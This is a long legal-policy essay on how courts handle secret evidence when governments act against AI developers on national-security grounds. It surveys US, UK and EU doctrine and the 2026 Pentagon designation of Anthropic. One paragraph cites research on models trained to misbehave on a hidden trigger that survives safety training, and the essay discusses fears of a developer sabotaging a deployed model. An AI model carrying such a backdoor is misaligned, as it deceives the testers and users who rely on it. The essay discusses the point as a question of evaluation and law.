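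Before he moved to intelligence, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes companies disclose information to investors. He has no experience in the technology industry. But KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) noted that he had already called AI a "national security issue", and his office has a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, which agencies often cite under Exemption 3. That duty would not automatically cover a rule for releasing commercial software, even if an intelligence official had written it.

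According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. Outsiders may find it hard to get the group's other records through FOIA, which applies to agencies. Courts have held that it does not cover White House staff who only advise and assist the president. If the Super Intelligence Force has no authority of its own, it might fall outside the law, and requesters would have to seek copies of its documents from its members' agencies.

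## Court cases decided on evidence one side cannot see

If the government ordered a developer to switch off a model, the developer could ask a court to set the order aside. The government might reply that the order is based on intelligence it cannot reveal. Judges have heard similar replies in cases about a plane crash, wind farms, terrorism suspects and a social media app. They sometimes exclude the secret evidence and sometimes read it themselves and rely on it.

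### Why intelligence is hard to contest

Details can identify a source. If only four people attended a meeting about a stolen AI model, an account of it puts all four under suspicion. Officials therefore often hide the date, the place and the exact words, but a party would need those details to show that the account was wrong.

Intelligence reports also mix what someone saw with what someone else concluded from it. A source might see engineers at a foreign agency using an American model, and an analyst might conclude that the agency has stolen a copy. But the engineers could have been using an ordinary paid account under a false name. Someone who reads only the conclusion cannot tell that the source never saw a stolen copy.

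Often only the accused knows the innocent explanation. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI asked a secret court for permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, partly because of his contacts with Russians. It did not tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general listed this among 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Page could have told the court himself, but the FBI could hardly ask a suspect to comment on a wiretap beforehand. That reason for secrecy does not apply to an order to switch off an AI model, because the developer will necessarily know about the order.

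### Excluding the evidence or showing it only to the judge

The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, so neither side can use it. When one side submits evidence ex parte, the judge reads it and may rely on it, but the other side does not see it.

Excluding secret evidence hurts whichever side needed it. A widow who needs a secret report to prove that the Air Force was careless may lose without it. When the government needs such a report to justify an order, excluding it should help the company challenging the order. But the government can sometimes ask the judge to dismiss the whole case by arguing that a fair trial would reveal secrets. If the judge agrees, the order stays in force although no court has examined the reasons for it.

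A judge who reads ex parte evidence may notice that an accusation is weak. But she hears from only one side and may not know which questions to ask about a computer network or a foreign agency. Judges approved the wiretap on Page four times without learning about his work with the other agency.

### *United States v. Reynolds*

The leading American case on state secrets is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

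The secretary of the Air Force formally claimed privilege, saying that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". Another official swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. The Air Force offered instead to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so he could decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded the widows damages.

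The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three. Under the Court's test, the head of the department that controls the evidence must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no amount of need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even in private.

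The justices had not read the report, but they reasoned that a report on a flight to test secret equipment would probably mention the equipment. They also thought that the widows could prove the cause of the crash by questioning the survivors, and so had shown little need for the report.

The Air Force declassified the accident report decades later, and the daughter of one of the dead observers found it in 2000. It contained no technical details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields meant to prevent engine fires and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. This was strong evidence for the widows, who had settled for about three quarters of the original award. The surviving crew could have described the fire, but they may not have known about the missing shields.

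The families went back to court and accused the Air Force of lying in its sworn statements. The government denied this in January 2004 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). A federal appeals court ruled for the government in 2005, finding that the families had not shown fraud because the statements could be read as a warning that the report would reveal how the B-29 itself worked. That concern was more believable in 1948 than it seems now. Even so, the Supreme Court's guess about the report's contents was largely wrong, and a judge could have found this out by reading it.

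According to the Federation of American Scientists, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the justices had at least two better options. They could have upheld the damages award or had a judge read the report in private. In 2008 Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter proposed a law that would generally have required judges to examine the evidence itself. Fisher told the Senate in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that Congress was the right body to set such procedures. Congress did not pass the bill.

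*Reynolds* may also be less applicable to an order against an AI model. In criminal cases, the government sometimes has to drop a prosecution if it will not give the accused evidence that would help the defense. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend this rule to the widows because they had brought the case and the government was only defending itself. A developer challenging an order would also have brought the case, but only because the government had acted against it first. The developer could argue that officials who shut down a business should not be able to withhold evidence that might clear it.

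### *Ralls* and the right to see unclassified evidence

In March 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. One of the sites was in restricted airspace used by the US Navy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials that reviews foreign purchases, decided that the deal threatened national security. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

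Ralls had filed a notice about the deal, met officials and answered their questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence. It sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the chance of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the government's own interest, including the burden of a better procedure.

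In July 2014, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for Ralls in *Ralls v CFIUS*. It held that the government must at least tell an affected party about the official action, give it the unclassified evidence behind the action, and let it respond. The judges said national security justified withholding only the classified evidence. The meetings with CFIUS were not enough, because Ralls could not tailor its answers to concerns that officials had not revealed.

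The government also argued in an earlier case about an Iranian opposition group that nothing the group might have said would have changed the decision. The judges replied that they could not assume this about a response nobody had heard. They followed the same reasoning in *Ralls*, although they were not sure that a better procedure would have changed the result.

The ruling had little effect on the outcome. Courts can review whether the procedure was fair but not the president's final judgment about the threat, according to Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review*. The judges sent the case back to a lower court so that Ralls could see the evidence and respond, according to Justia's summary of *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that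 CFIUS handed over 3,487 pages of unclassified documents in November 2014. The version of that article published by Mondaq warned investors that the case had not changed the decision to make Ralls sell. The two sides settled in 2015.

Officials also have an incentive under *Ralls* to classify more of the file, because the company has a right to see only the unclassified evidence. Late in the case, the government suggested that executive privilege might also protect some of the unclassified documents, and the judges left that question for the lower court.

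The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, has gone further. In 2011 it ruled on a case in which the Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, partly on the basis of classified evidence. The judges allowed the Treasury to use the evidence but said it should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. But they let the decision against the charity stand because they thought these steps would not have changed it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in California, so a developer's choice of court could affect how much it learns about the evidence against it.

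### How the courts avoided the secret evidence about TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app by January 19, 2025, or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. The government replied that China could use the app to collect Americans' data and secretly change what they saw. It gave the court filings that contained classified evidence, and TikTok received only redacted copies.

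TikTok asked the judges not to use the classified evidence. As an alternative, it proposed that the court appoint a special master, an independent person who "could mitigate the prejudice" to TikTok (quoted in Lawfare).

The D.C. Circuit (2024), which had also decided *Ralls*, upheld the law on December 6, 2024. It accepted the classified material for filing but stated that its decision rested "solely on the unredacted, public filings", so it saw no need to rule on the special master. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) also upheld the law without referring to the secret evidence. Neither court decided whether a judge could have relied on that evidence.

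At the Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that the government had given TikTok's lawyers no way to review the evidence. He noted that American allies often let opposing lawyers see such material, according to SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case*. In his written opinion, he said that secret evidence raised "obvious constitutional concerns", but that there might be a fair way to handle it and Congress or the committee that writes court rules could look for one.

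TikTok lost even though the judges ignored the secret evidence. TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) claims that the government repeatedly admitted it had no evidence that China had ever manipulated content on the American app or misused its users' data. But the justices asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence about what China might do. Public evidence that China had spent years collecting data on Americans, and could force its companies to hand data over, was enough. When judges require so little proof, the government may not need secret evidence to win.

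The justices gave this much weight to the government's judgment partly because Congress had passed the law after years of public debate and negotiations with TikTok. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress does not have to compile the record that courts expect from an agency. An order that an official issues in one evening seems to deserve less trust. But the export law behind the June order against Anthropic exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a developer challenging a similar order would probably have to argue that it violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress had granted.

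### Closed material procedures and special advocates

Britain has a formal system for using secret evidence in court. It began in 1997 with deportation cases, after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that a suspected Sikh militant could not properly challenge his detention. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended the system to ordinary civil lawsuits. A typical closed material procedure works as follows:

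1. The government asks the judge to allow the procedure. She may agree if the case involves evidence whose disclosure would damage national security and if closed hearings would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice".
2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, to represent the interests of the party that cannot see the evidence. That party is not her client in the usual sense, and it has its own lawyers as well.
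3. Before reading the secret evidence, the special advocate can talk freely with the party and its lawyers. She tries to learn what they would say to any accusation that might come up.
4. The government gives her the secret evidence. From then on she may not discuss the case with the party unless the judge gives permission, and the government can object to any message she wants to send. The party may still write to her, but she cannot reply beyond confirming that she received the letter.
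5. In a private hearing, she argues that the party should see more of the evidence. The judge can order the government to disclose a document or write a gist of it. If the government refuses, the judge can stop it from relying on the point or make it concede the point.
6. The judge hears the public evidence with everyone present. The party and its ordinary lawyers leave for the closed part, where the special advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses.
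7. The judge usually writes one judgment for everyone and another that only people with clearance may read.

The rule against taking instructions after reading the evidence exists because a question can reveal a secret. If the special advocate asked a developer whether a certain contractor had copied files on March 3, the developer would know whom the government suspected and roughly what its source had seen. But if she can't ask, she may not learn that the contractor was making a routine backup.

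The special advocate can ask the judge for permission, but the government then sees her question and may work out her strategy from it. In 2011 a large majority of Britain's special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair. They had also complained that in practice they could not call their own expert witnesses. That would be a serious problem in an AI case, where much could depend on whether a server log shows a theft or normal use.

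### How much the gist must include

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain detained several foreign terrorism suspects without trial. They could challenge their detention with the help of special advocates, but the government kept much of the evidence secret from the detainees. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate was not enough unless the detainee knew enough about the accusations to give the advocate useful instructions.

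The judges compared what each detainee had learned about the case against him. A detainee accused of buying particular equipment or meeting named people at stated times could deny or explain it. But some detainees had learned only that they were accused of raising money, and the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was secret. They could admit to raising money for charity but had no way to answer the allegation that it was linked to terrorism. The court found violations for four detainees.

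A few months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, Britain's highest court applied the ruling to control orders, which let ministers impose curfews and other restrictions on suspects who had not been convicted of a crime. The court held that a suspect must receive a gist specific enough to let him instruct his special advocate, however strong the secret evidence appears. The government may withhold the source and the details. But if it discloses only general accusations and its case depends mainly on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair.

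Lord Hoffmann thought the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system, but agreed that Britain had to follow it. Lord Phillips was more sympathetic to the ruling and doubted that judges could safely decide that a suspect had no possible answer to evidence he had never seen. After the judgment, the government dropped AF's control order instead of disclosing more. A right to the gist of the evidence can therefore force officials to either reveal a secret or lift a restriction, and lifting it may leave a dangerous person free.

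A company might not receive the same protection, because both cases were about personal liberty. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance was not always entitled to a gist of the secret evidence. But in 2010 a British appeals court required disclosure similar to that in the liberty cases for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial markets because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear program. An order that stops a developer from selling its main model looks more like the bank's case than the immigration officer's.

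The rest of the Bank Mellat dispute suggests that courts may need secret evidence less often than governments claim. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court reluctantly held its first closed hearing because the Treasury said the judges had to read a lower court's secret judgment. They found nothing in it that affected their reasoning. A majority then struck down the order. One reason, which the bank could argue without seeing any intelligence, was that the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk.

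### *Kadi II* in the European Union

The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a United Nations committee put him on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda in 2001. The EU's highest court threw out the first freeze in 2008, mainly because nobody had told him why he was on the list. The European Commission then sent him a short statement of reasons from the UN committee, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

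In *Kadi II* (2013), the court explained how judges should review such a decision. The authorities must give the person their reasons, let him respond, and examine his response carefully. If he goes to court, they must show that at least one of their reasons has a solid factual basis and is enough to support the decision, and he does not have to prove his innocence.

The authorities need not show the judges every document, but the court decides the case without any evidence they withhold from it. The authorities may also ask the judges to keep certain evidence from the person, and the judges then decide whether the need for secrecy is real. If it is, they can give him a summary. They must also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because he had no full opportunity to answer it.

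The court applied these rules to the statement of reasons and found one accusation too vague, because it did not name the Albanian companies through which Kadi had supposedly sent money to extremists. Other accusations were specific enough for him to answer, and he had answered them in detail, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support them, so Kadi won. This standard is stricter than the one in *Ralls*, which lets a company see unclassified evidence but does not require the president to prove any of it.

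### One secret source in each system

Suppose an official orders a developer to switch off a model for 60 days. Her main evidence is a report from a source inside a foreign intelligence service, who says the service got a copy of the model's weights from one of the developer's contractors and has had it since March. Suppose also that the source is mistaken, and the service has been using the developer's normal hosted model through an account with a reseller. The developer's records would show this if anyone knew to look.

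A developer that is told only "national security" cannot say much in response. If it learns that the government believes someone has copied the weights, it can search for unusual transfers and suspicious accounts, and point out that switching off the hosted model would not remove a copy from a foreign computer. An official might reply that she needs time to find the leak before the thief takes a newer version. The developer could then offer a narrower measure, such as cutting off its contractors' access while it investigates.

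The table compares what would probably happen under each approach. The European rows describe a hypothetical case in which a British or EU authority issued a similar order.

| Approach | What the developer would learn | What it could argue | Who would test the source's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets privilege | That officials are withholding intelligence, and a general reason for doing so | That the public evidence does not support the order, unless the judge dismisses the case | Perhaps nobody |
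| *Ralls* | The unclassified part of the file | That the unclassified evidence is wrong | Nobody outside the government |
| Ex parte evidence | The same unclassified material | The same arguments, plus guesses about the secret evidence | The judge, hearing only the government |
| Closed procedure without a gist | The public part of the case | General points, passed to the special advocate before she reads the report | The special advocate and the judge |
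| Closed procedure with a gist | That a foreign service has allegedly had the weights since about March | That the service used a reseller's account, and that the order cannot remove a copy | The special advocate and the judge, with the developer's explanation |
| *Kadi II* | A specific statement of reasons, and possibly a summary of the secret evidence | The same points, and that the authorities have not proved their reason | The judges, who may give untested evidence less weight |

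A good special advocate could find part of the mistake without a gist. She might ask the government's witness whether the source had seen the weights or had only seen people using the model. But she would be unlikely to think of the reseller unless the developer had mentioned it before she read the report. The gist solves this problem in one sentence, and the government could leave the contractor out of it to protect its source.

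Under American law, the developer's best chance of getting such a sentence would be to cite the Al Haramain ruling. It could also hope that officials had left the accusation in an unclassified document, such as a letter asking about the security of its weights. Courts in Washington would not require the government to summarize classified evidence.

No court seems to have applied any of these rules to secret evidence that an AI model is dangerous or stolen. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit against the June order ended before a judge could consider the evidence, and Anthropic's disputes over its Pentagon designation are about restrictions on a supplier. The TikTok case involved an algorithm that recommends videos, but the justices based their decision on data collection and stressed that the ruling was narrow. The due process principle in *Ralls* is general enough to cover a developer with property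 in the United States. The British and EU rules could also apply to an order against an AI company, but it is uncertain how detailed a gist a court would require.

### How much should judges defer to officials?

Judges often accept officials' assessments of national security because officials know more about it. A judge may see one intelligence report in a year, while an analyst compares it with hundreds of others. The judge may also fail to notice that a harmless-looking detail would identify a source. Few judges are trained to make predictions about foreign countries, and in the TikTok case Justice Gorsuch quoted an older opinion that called such predictions a kind of "prophecy".

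The cost of a mistake can also favor the government. Suppose that wrongly lifting an order would cause $900 million in damage and that wrongly keeping it would cost the developer and its customers $100 million. If *p* is the probability that the accusation is true, a judge who wants to minimize the expected damage should keep the order when

*p* × 900 > (1 − *p*) × 100, or *p* > 0.10.

If she concludes from the secret report that there is a 30% chance that a foreign service has the model, she should keep the order even though the accusation is probably false. But the developer's answer could still change her decision. If its records show that the service was using a reseller's account, and this lowers the probability to 5%, she should lift the order.

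The calculation should include only the damage that the order would prevent. If the service already has a copy, switching off the hosted model might prevent a tenth of the $900 million. The judge should then keep the order only if *p* is above about 0.53, so the same 30% is no longer enough. She can ask how an order would reduce the danger without being an expert on espionage, but she needs to know what the danger is, and officials who exaggerate it can make a weak accusation look sufficient.

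Officials have reasons to exaggerate the harm disclosure would do. They may lose their careers for releasing a damaging secret but rarely suffer for keeping a harmless document secret. Secrecy can also hide embarrassing mistakes. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's top lawyer before the Supreme Court, argued that newspapers would gravely harm national security by publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any sign of such harm.

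The case of Rahinah Ibrahim shows how long a simple error can last. Police detained Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco's airport in January 2005 because her name was on the no-fly list. The government fought her lawsuit for years and claimed the state secrets privilege over some of the evidence. Shortly before the trial in 2013, it emerged that an FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. The judge could recognize that mistake from the form and the agent's testimony, without special knowledge of terrorism.

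Cases in which officials told the truth and kept the secret rarely become public, so such examples do not show how often officials exaggerate. But the examples do suggest that judges should defer to officials less about past events than about predictions. A court can decide whether someone copied a model in March by examining files, accounts and witnesses, as courts do every day. A judge will find it much harder to assess what a foreign service would do with the copy, and officials have a better claim to her trust there. That prediction matters only if the copying happened, so she should insist on good evidence of the copying before she defers about anything else.

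## Notice and reasons when an order cannot wait

Courts usually examine an emergency decision after it has taken effect. By then a company may have lost customers over a mistake it could have corrected with one letter, so lawmakers have added safeguards that can work sooner. Notice means that an official tells the affected party what she is about to order or has just ordered. Giving reasons means that she explains why, in enough detail for the party to answer. A chance to reply means that she considers the answer before making a final decision. Review after the event means that the same official or a judge, with the power to change the decision, reconsiders it once it is in force.

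Officials have long been able to act before holding a hearing when delay is dangerous. In 1906 Chicago health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold storage warehouse had gone bad, and demanded that the warehouse company hand them over to be destroyed. The company wanted a hearing first. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could destroy dangerous food immediately, because the owner could sue for damages afterward if the inspectors were wrong.

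Urgency is therefore a good reason to postpone the target's reply, and often to postpone notice. If a warning would let the target defeat the order, for example by emptying a bank account before the government freezes it, the official need not give advance notice. But urgency is a poor justification for withholding reasons. Anyone who decides to act within hours must already have a reason, and can write a short version of it in minutes. She may want to keep it secret because of what it reveals, but that is a separate justification from urgency. Urgency also cannot justify removing later review, which can happen once the emergency is over.

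### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

The Defense Department's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk tested all of these safeguards. In the fall of 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance. Officials replied that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

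On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

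At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and wrote, "This decision is final." Officials prepared the supporting documents over the next few days.

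| Document | Date on it | When Anthropic received it |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | February 27 | The same day, with the public |
| Four-page risk memo | March 2 | After it sued on March 9 |
| Notices under the two statutes | March 3 | March 4 |
| Determination under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | March 3 | After it sued on March 9 |
| Determination under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | March 3 | March 19 |

Hegseth's ultimatum gave Anthropic some warning, and the company knew which contract terms he objected to. But he had not told it that its technology was unsafe or open to sabotage, the main argument of the risk memo. Anthropic could therefore prepare for the penalty, but it did not know the accusation it would have to answer. The March 4 letter gave it 30 days to ask for reconsideration of an order that was already in force.

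### What the two statutes require

Section 3252 allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require the secretary to warn the supplier or hear its reply.

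Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers a risk from "any person", not just an adversary, and gives the supplier more protection. The normal procedure has four steps:

1. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers jointly recommend action because of a significant supply chain risk.
2. The agency notifies the supplier and tells it as much about the basis for the recommendation as national security and law enforcement allow. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
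3. The head of the agency considers the response and makes written findings, including that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
4. The agency informs Congress and explains why milder measures would not have worked.

If an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the head of the agency can make the determination before notifying the supplier. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, the agency must still send the notice, consider the reply promptly and make any appropriate changes. It must also describe the emergency to Congress.

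Section 3252 allows the secretary to keep the basis for his action secret if he finds that disclosing it would be more dangerous than withholding it. According to a passage quoted by *Lawfare*, an action under that authority is not "subject to review in a bid protest" or in any federal court. *Lawfare* suggests this bar may cover only the decision to keep the information secret, not the designation. If judges read the bar more broadly, an official could avoid some court challenges by withholding his reasons.

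Under 41 U.S.C. 1327, a supplier has 60 days after notice to challenge a section 4713 action in the D.C. Circuit, as Lawfare explains. The government gives the supplier the unclassified record, apart from privileged or otherwise protected material. It gives classified evidence only to the judges, who may rely on it but may never release it to the supplier. Section 1327 does not provide for a gist or a special advocate. The judges can set an action aside if it lacks substantial support in either the open record or the secret evidence, so secret evidence alone could be enough to uphold it.

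### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the case under section 3252 and ruled for the company on August 27. The government had filed the entire administrative record, the documents behind its decision, on the court's public docket.

The risk memo was the only analysis supporting the designation. Its author, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn statements that the model stays fixed once the department or a contractor has installed it. They said Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what military users type, and that any update requires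 a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving.

The government offered no evidence against this account. On March 17 Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the model before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left that claim out and discussed only the risk of updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that access to a running model was not the department's "true concern". The department was now worried that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

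Lin replied that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version, so this danger was not urgent. She also noted that the government had not shown its own tests to be inadequate. That does not prove the tests would work. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and that standard safety training often failed to remove the behavior. A tester who did not know the trigger might miss the behavior.

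The Pentagon could have made this argument, but it applies to any company's model. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it could not evaluate them like hardware. According to Lin, the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

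The government had to rely on its distrust of Anthropic to explain why it had singled out the company. Officials cited Anthropic's contract restrictions and its public criticism. Michael said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to exceed a restriction. He also said an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not include the executive's reason. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing the government.

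Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The company could easily have corrected the memo's mistake about how Claude works if officials had shown it the memo. Real urgency can justify acting before a hearing, but Lin found none here, and the public record ruled out secrecy as the reason for not giving notice. The Pentagon had also allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude, which makes an emergency hard to believe. Officials could answer that replacing important software takes time, but they would still have to explain why they could not spend the first few weeks hearing from Anthropic.

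The Pentagon had also skipped some of the safeguards in section 3252. The risk assessment did not come from the intelligence under secretary, and Hegseth discussed no milder measures in his written finding or his letters to Congress. Lin accepted that judges owe officials deference on national security, but she wrote that even "maximum deference" could not justify a finding with no stated basis. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

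Joel Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. He had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which the ruling permits, but it does not show that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage.

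### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference with military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In their order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what kind of urgency justifies shortened procedures.

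Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. On September 25 the court ruled against Anthropic, two to one. The court had essentially the same record as Lin, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq, and the public docket lists no classified filing.

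Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the broader definition in section 4713. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. A supplier could therefore be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company has no access to the installed model. On this reading, the government did not need the sabotage theory that had failed in California. The majority also gave the Pentagon more deference because the decision involved assessing national security.

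Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for hostile suppliers that secretly tamper with products. By the majority's reasoning, she wrote, a contractor ready to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her dissent was entirely about this definition, according to CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The Clearinghouse summarizes her as thinking that Anthropic did fit the definition, but it appears to have left out a "not", since CCIA's long quotations from her dissent support the opposite reading.

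The difference between the statutes explains why the two courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, but it does not explain all their disagreements. Lin thought officials had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought they had reacted to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Both statutes also require officials to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. Lin found only "boilerplate" on that point, but the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's showing. On both questions, the judges appear to have drawn opposite conclusions from largely the same evidence, partly because they trusted the officials to different degrees.

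Both rulings remained in effect in the fall. Lin's order blocked the designation under section 3252, while the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under section 4713. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to fight Lin's ruling, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed. It had appealed her preliminary order of March 26, and the two sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

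### Would a reply have changed anything?

According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure before acting, but that this was harmless error. Under this doctrine, a court leaves a decision in place if a procedural mistake did not affect it. That often makes sense. For example, if an official must revoke the license of any driver with a certain conviction, and nobody disputes the conviction, sending the case back over a missing letter would not change the result.

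The two courts applied the doctrine to different questions. Under section 3252, the main question was whether Anthropic might sabotage a military system, so the company's explanation of how Claude works was directly relevant. The strongest argument that the error was harmless comes from the majority's reading of section 4713, under which Anthropic was a risk because of restrictions that it openly defended. It had already argued about them with the Pentagon for months, so a letter denying that it had a backdoor would not have helped.

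But under section 4713 the head of an agency may exclude a supplier and doesn't have to, so a reply could have persuaded Hegseth to choose a milder measure even if he still thought Anthropic was a risk. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic could have proposed an orderly transfer, or a ban limited to systems in which the restrictions might interfere with operations. Congress evidently thought such arguments could matter, since it required officials to consider the supplier's response before deciding whether milder measures were available.

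Events around the designation also suggest that the outcome was not inevitable. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The ordinary 30-day reply period would have given them until early April to finish the deal, though the talks might still have failed.

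The department's later refusal to reverse the designation is the strongest evidence that a reply would have failed, but it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done with a reply in early March, before signing anything. Anthropic had received the department's decision on reconsideration by June 4, and the designation under section 4713 remained in force. By then, officials had defended the designation in two courts for nearly three months, and Hegseth had called it final before anyone wrote the risk assessment.

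In the California case, the government cited Hegseth's firmness, telling Lin that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment". If judges accept this as proof that a missed step was harmless, an official benefits from having made up his mind before hearing the other side. Lin replied that Hegseth might still have changed his mind with better information. She quoted *Hesai*, a case about a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit had held in that case in August, as it had in the *Ralls* wind farm case, that it "cannot presume" a chance to respond would have had no effect.

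That ruling came five weeks before the same court found the Pentagon's error harmless in Anthropic's case. The two decisions may be compatible. In *Hesai*, the judges found a constitutional violation, while Anthropic's complaint about notice under section 4713 concerned steps required by statute, and the majority relied on undisputed facts. But the reasoning in *Hesai* seems better suited to a decision that depends so heavily on an official's judgment. When the law leaves the official no choice, judges can more safely presume that a reply would have been useless.

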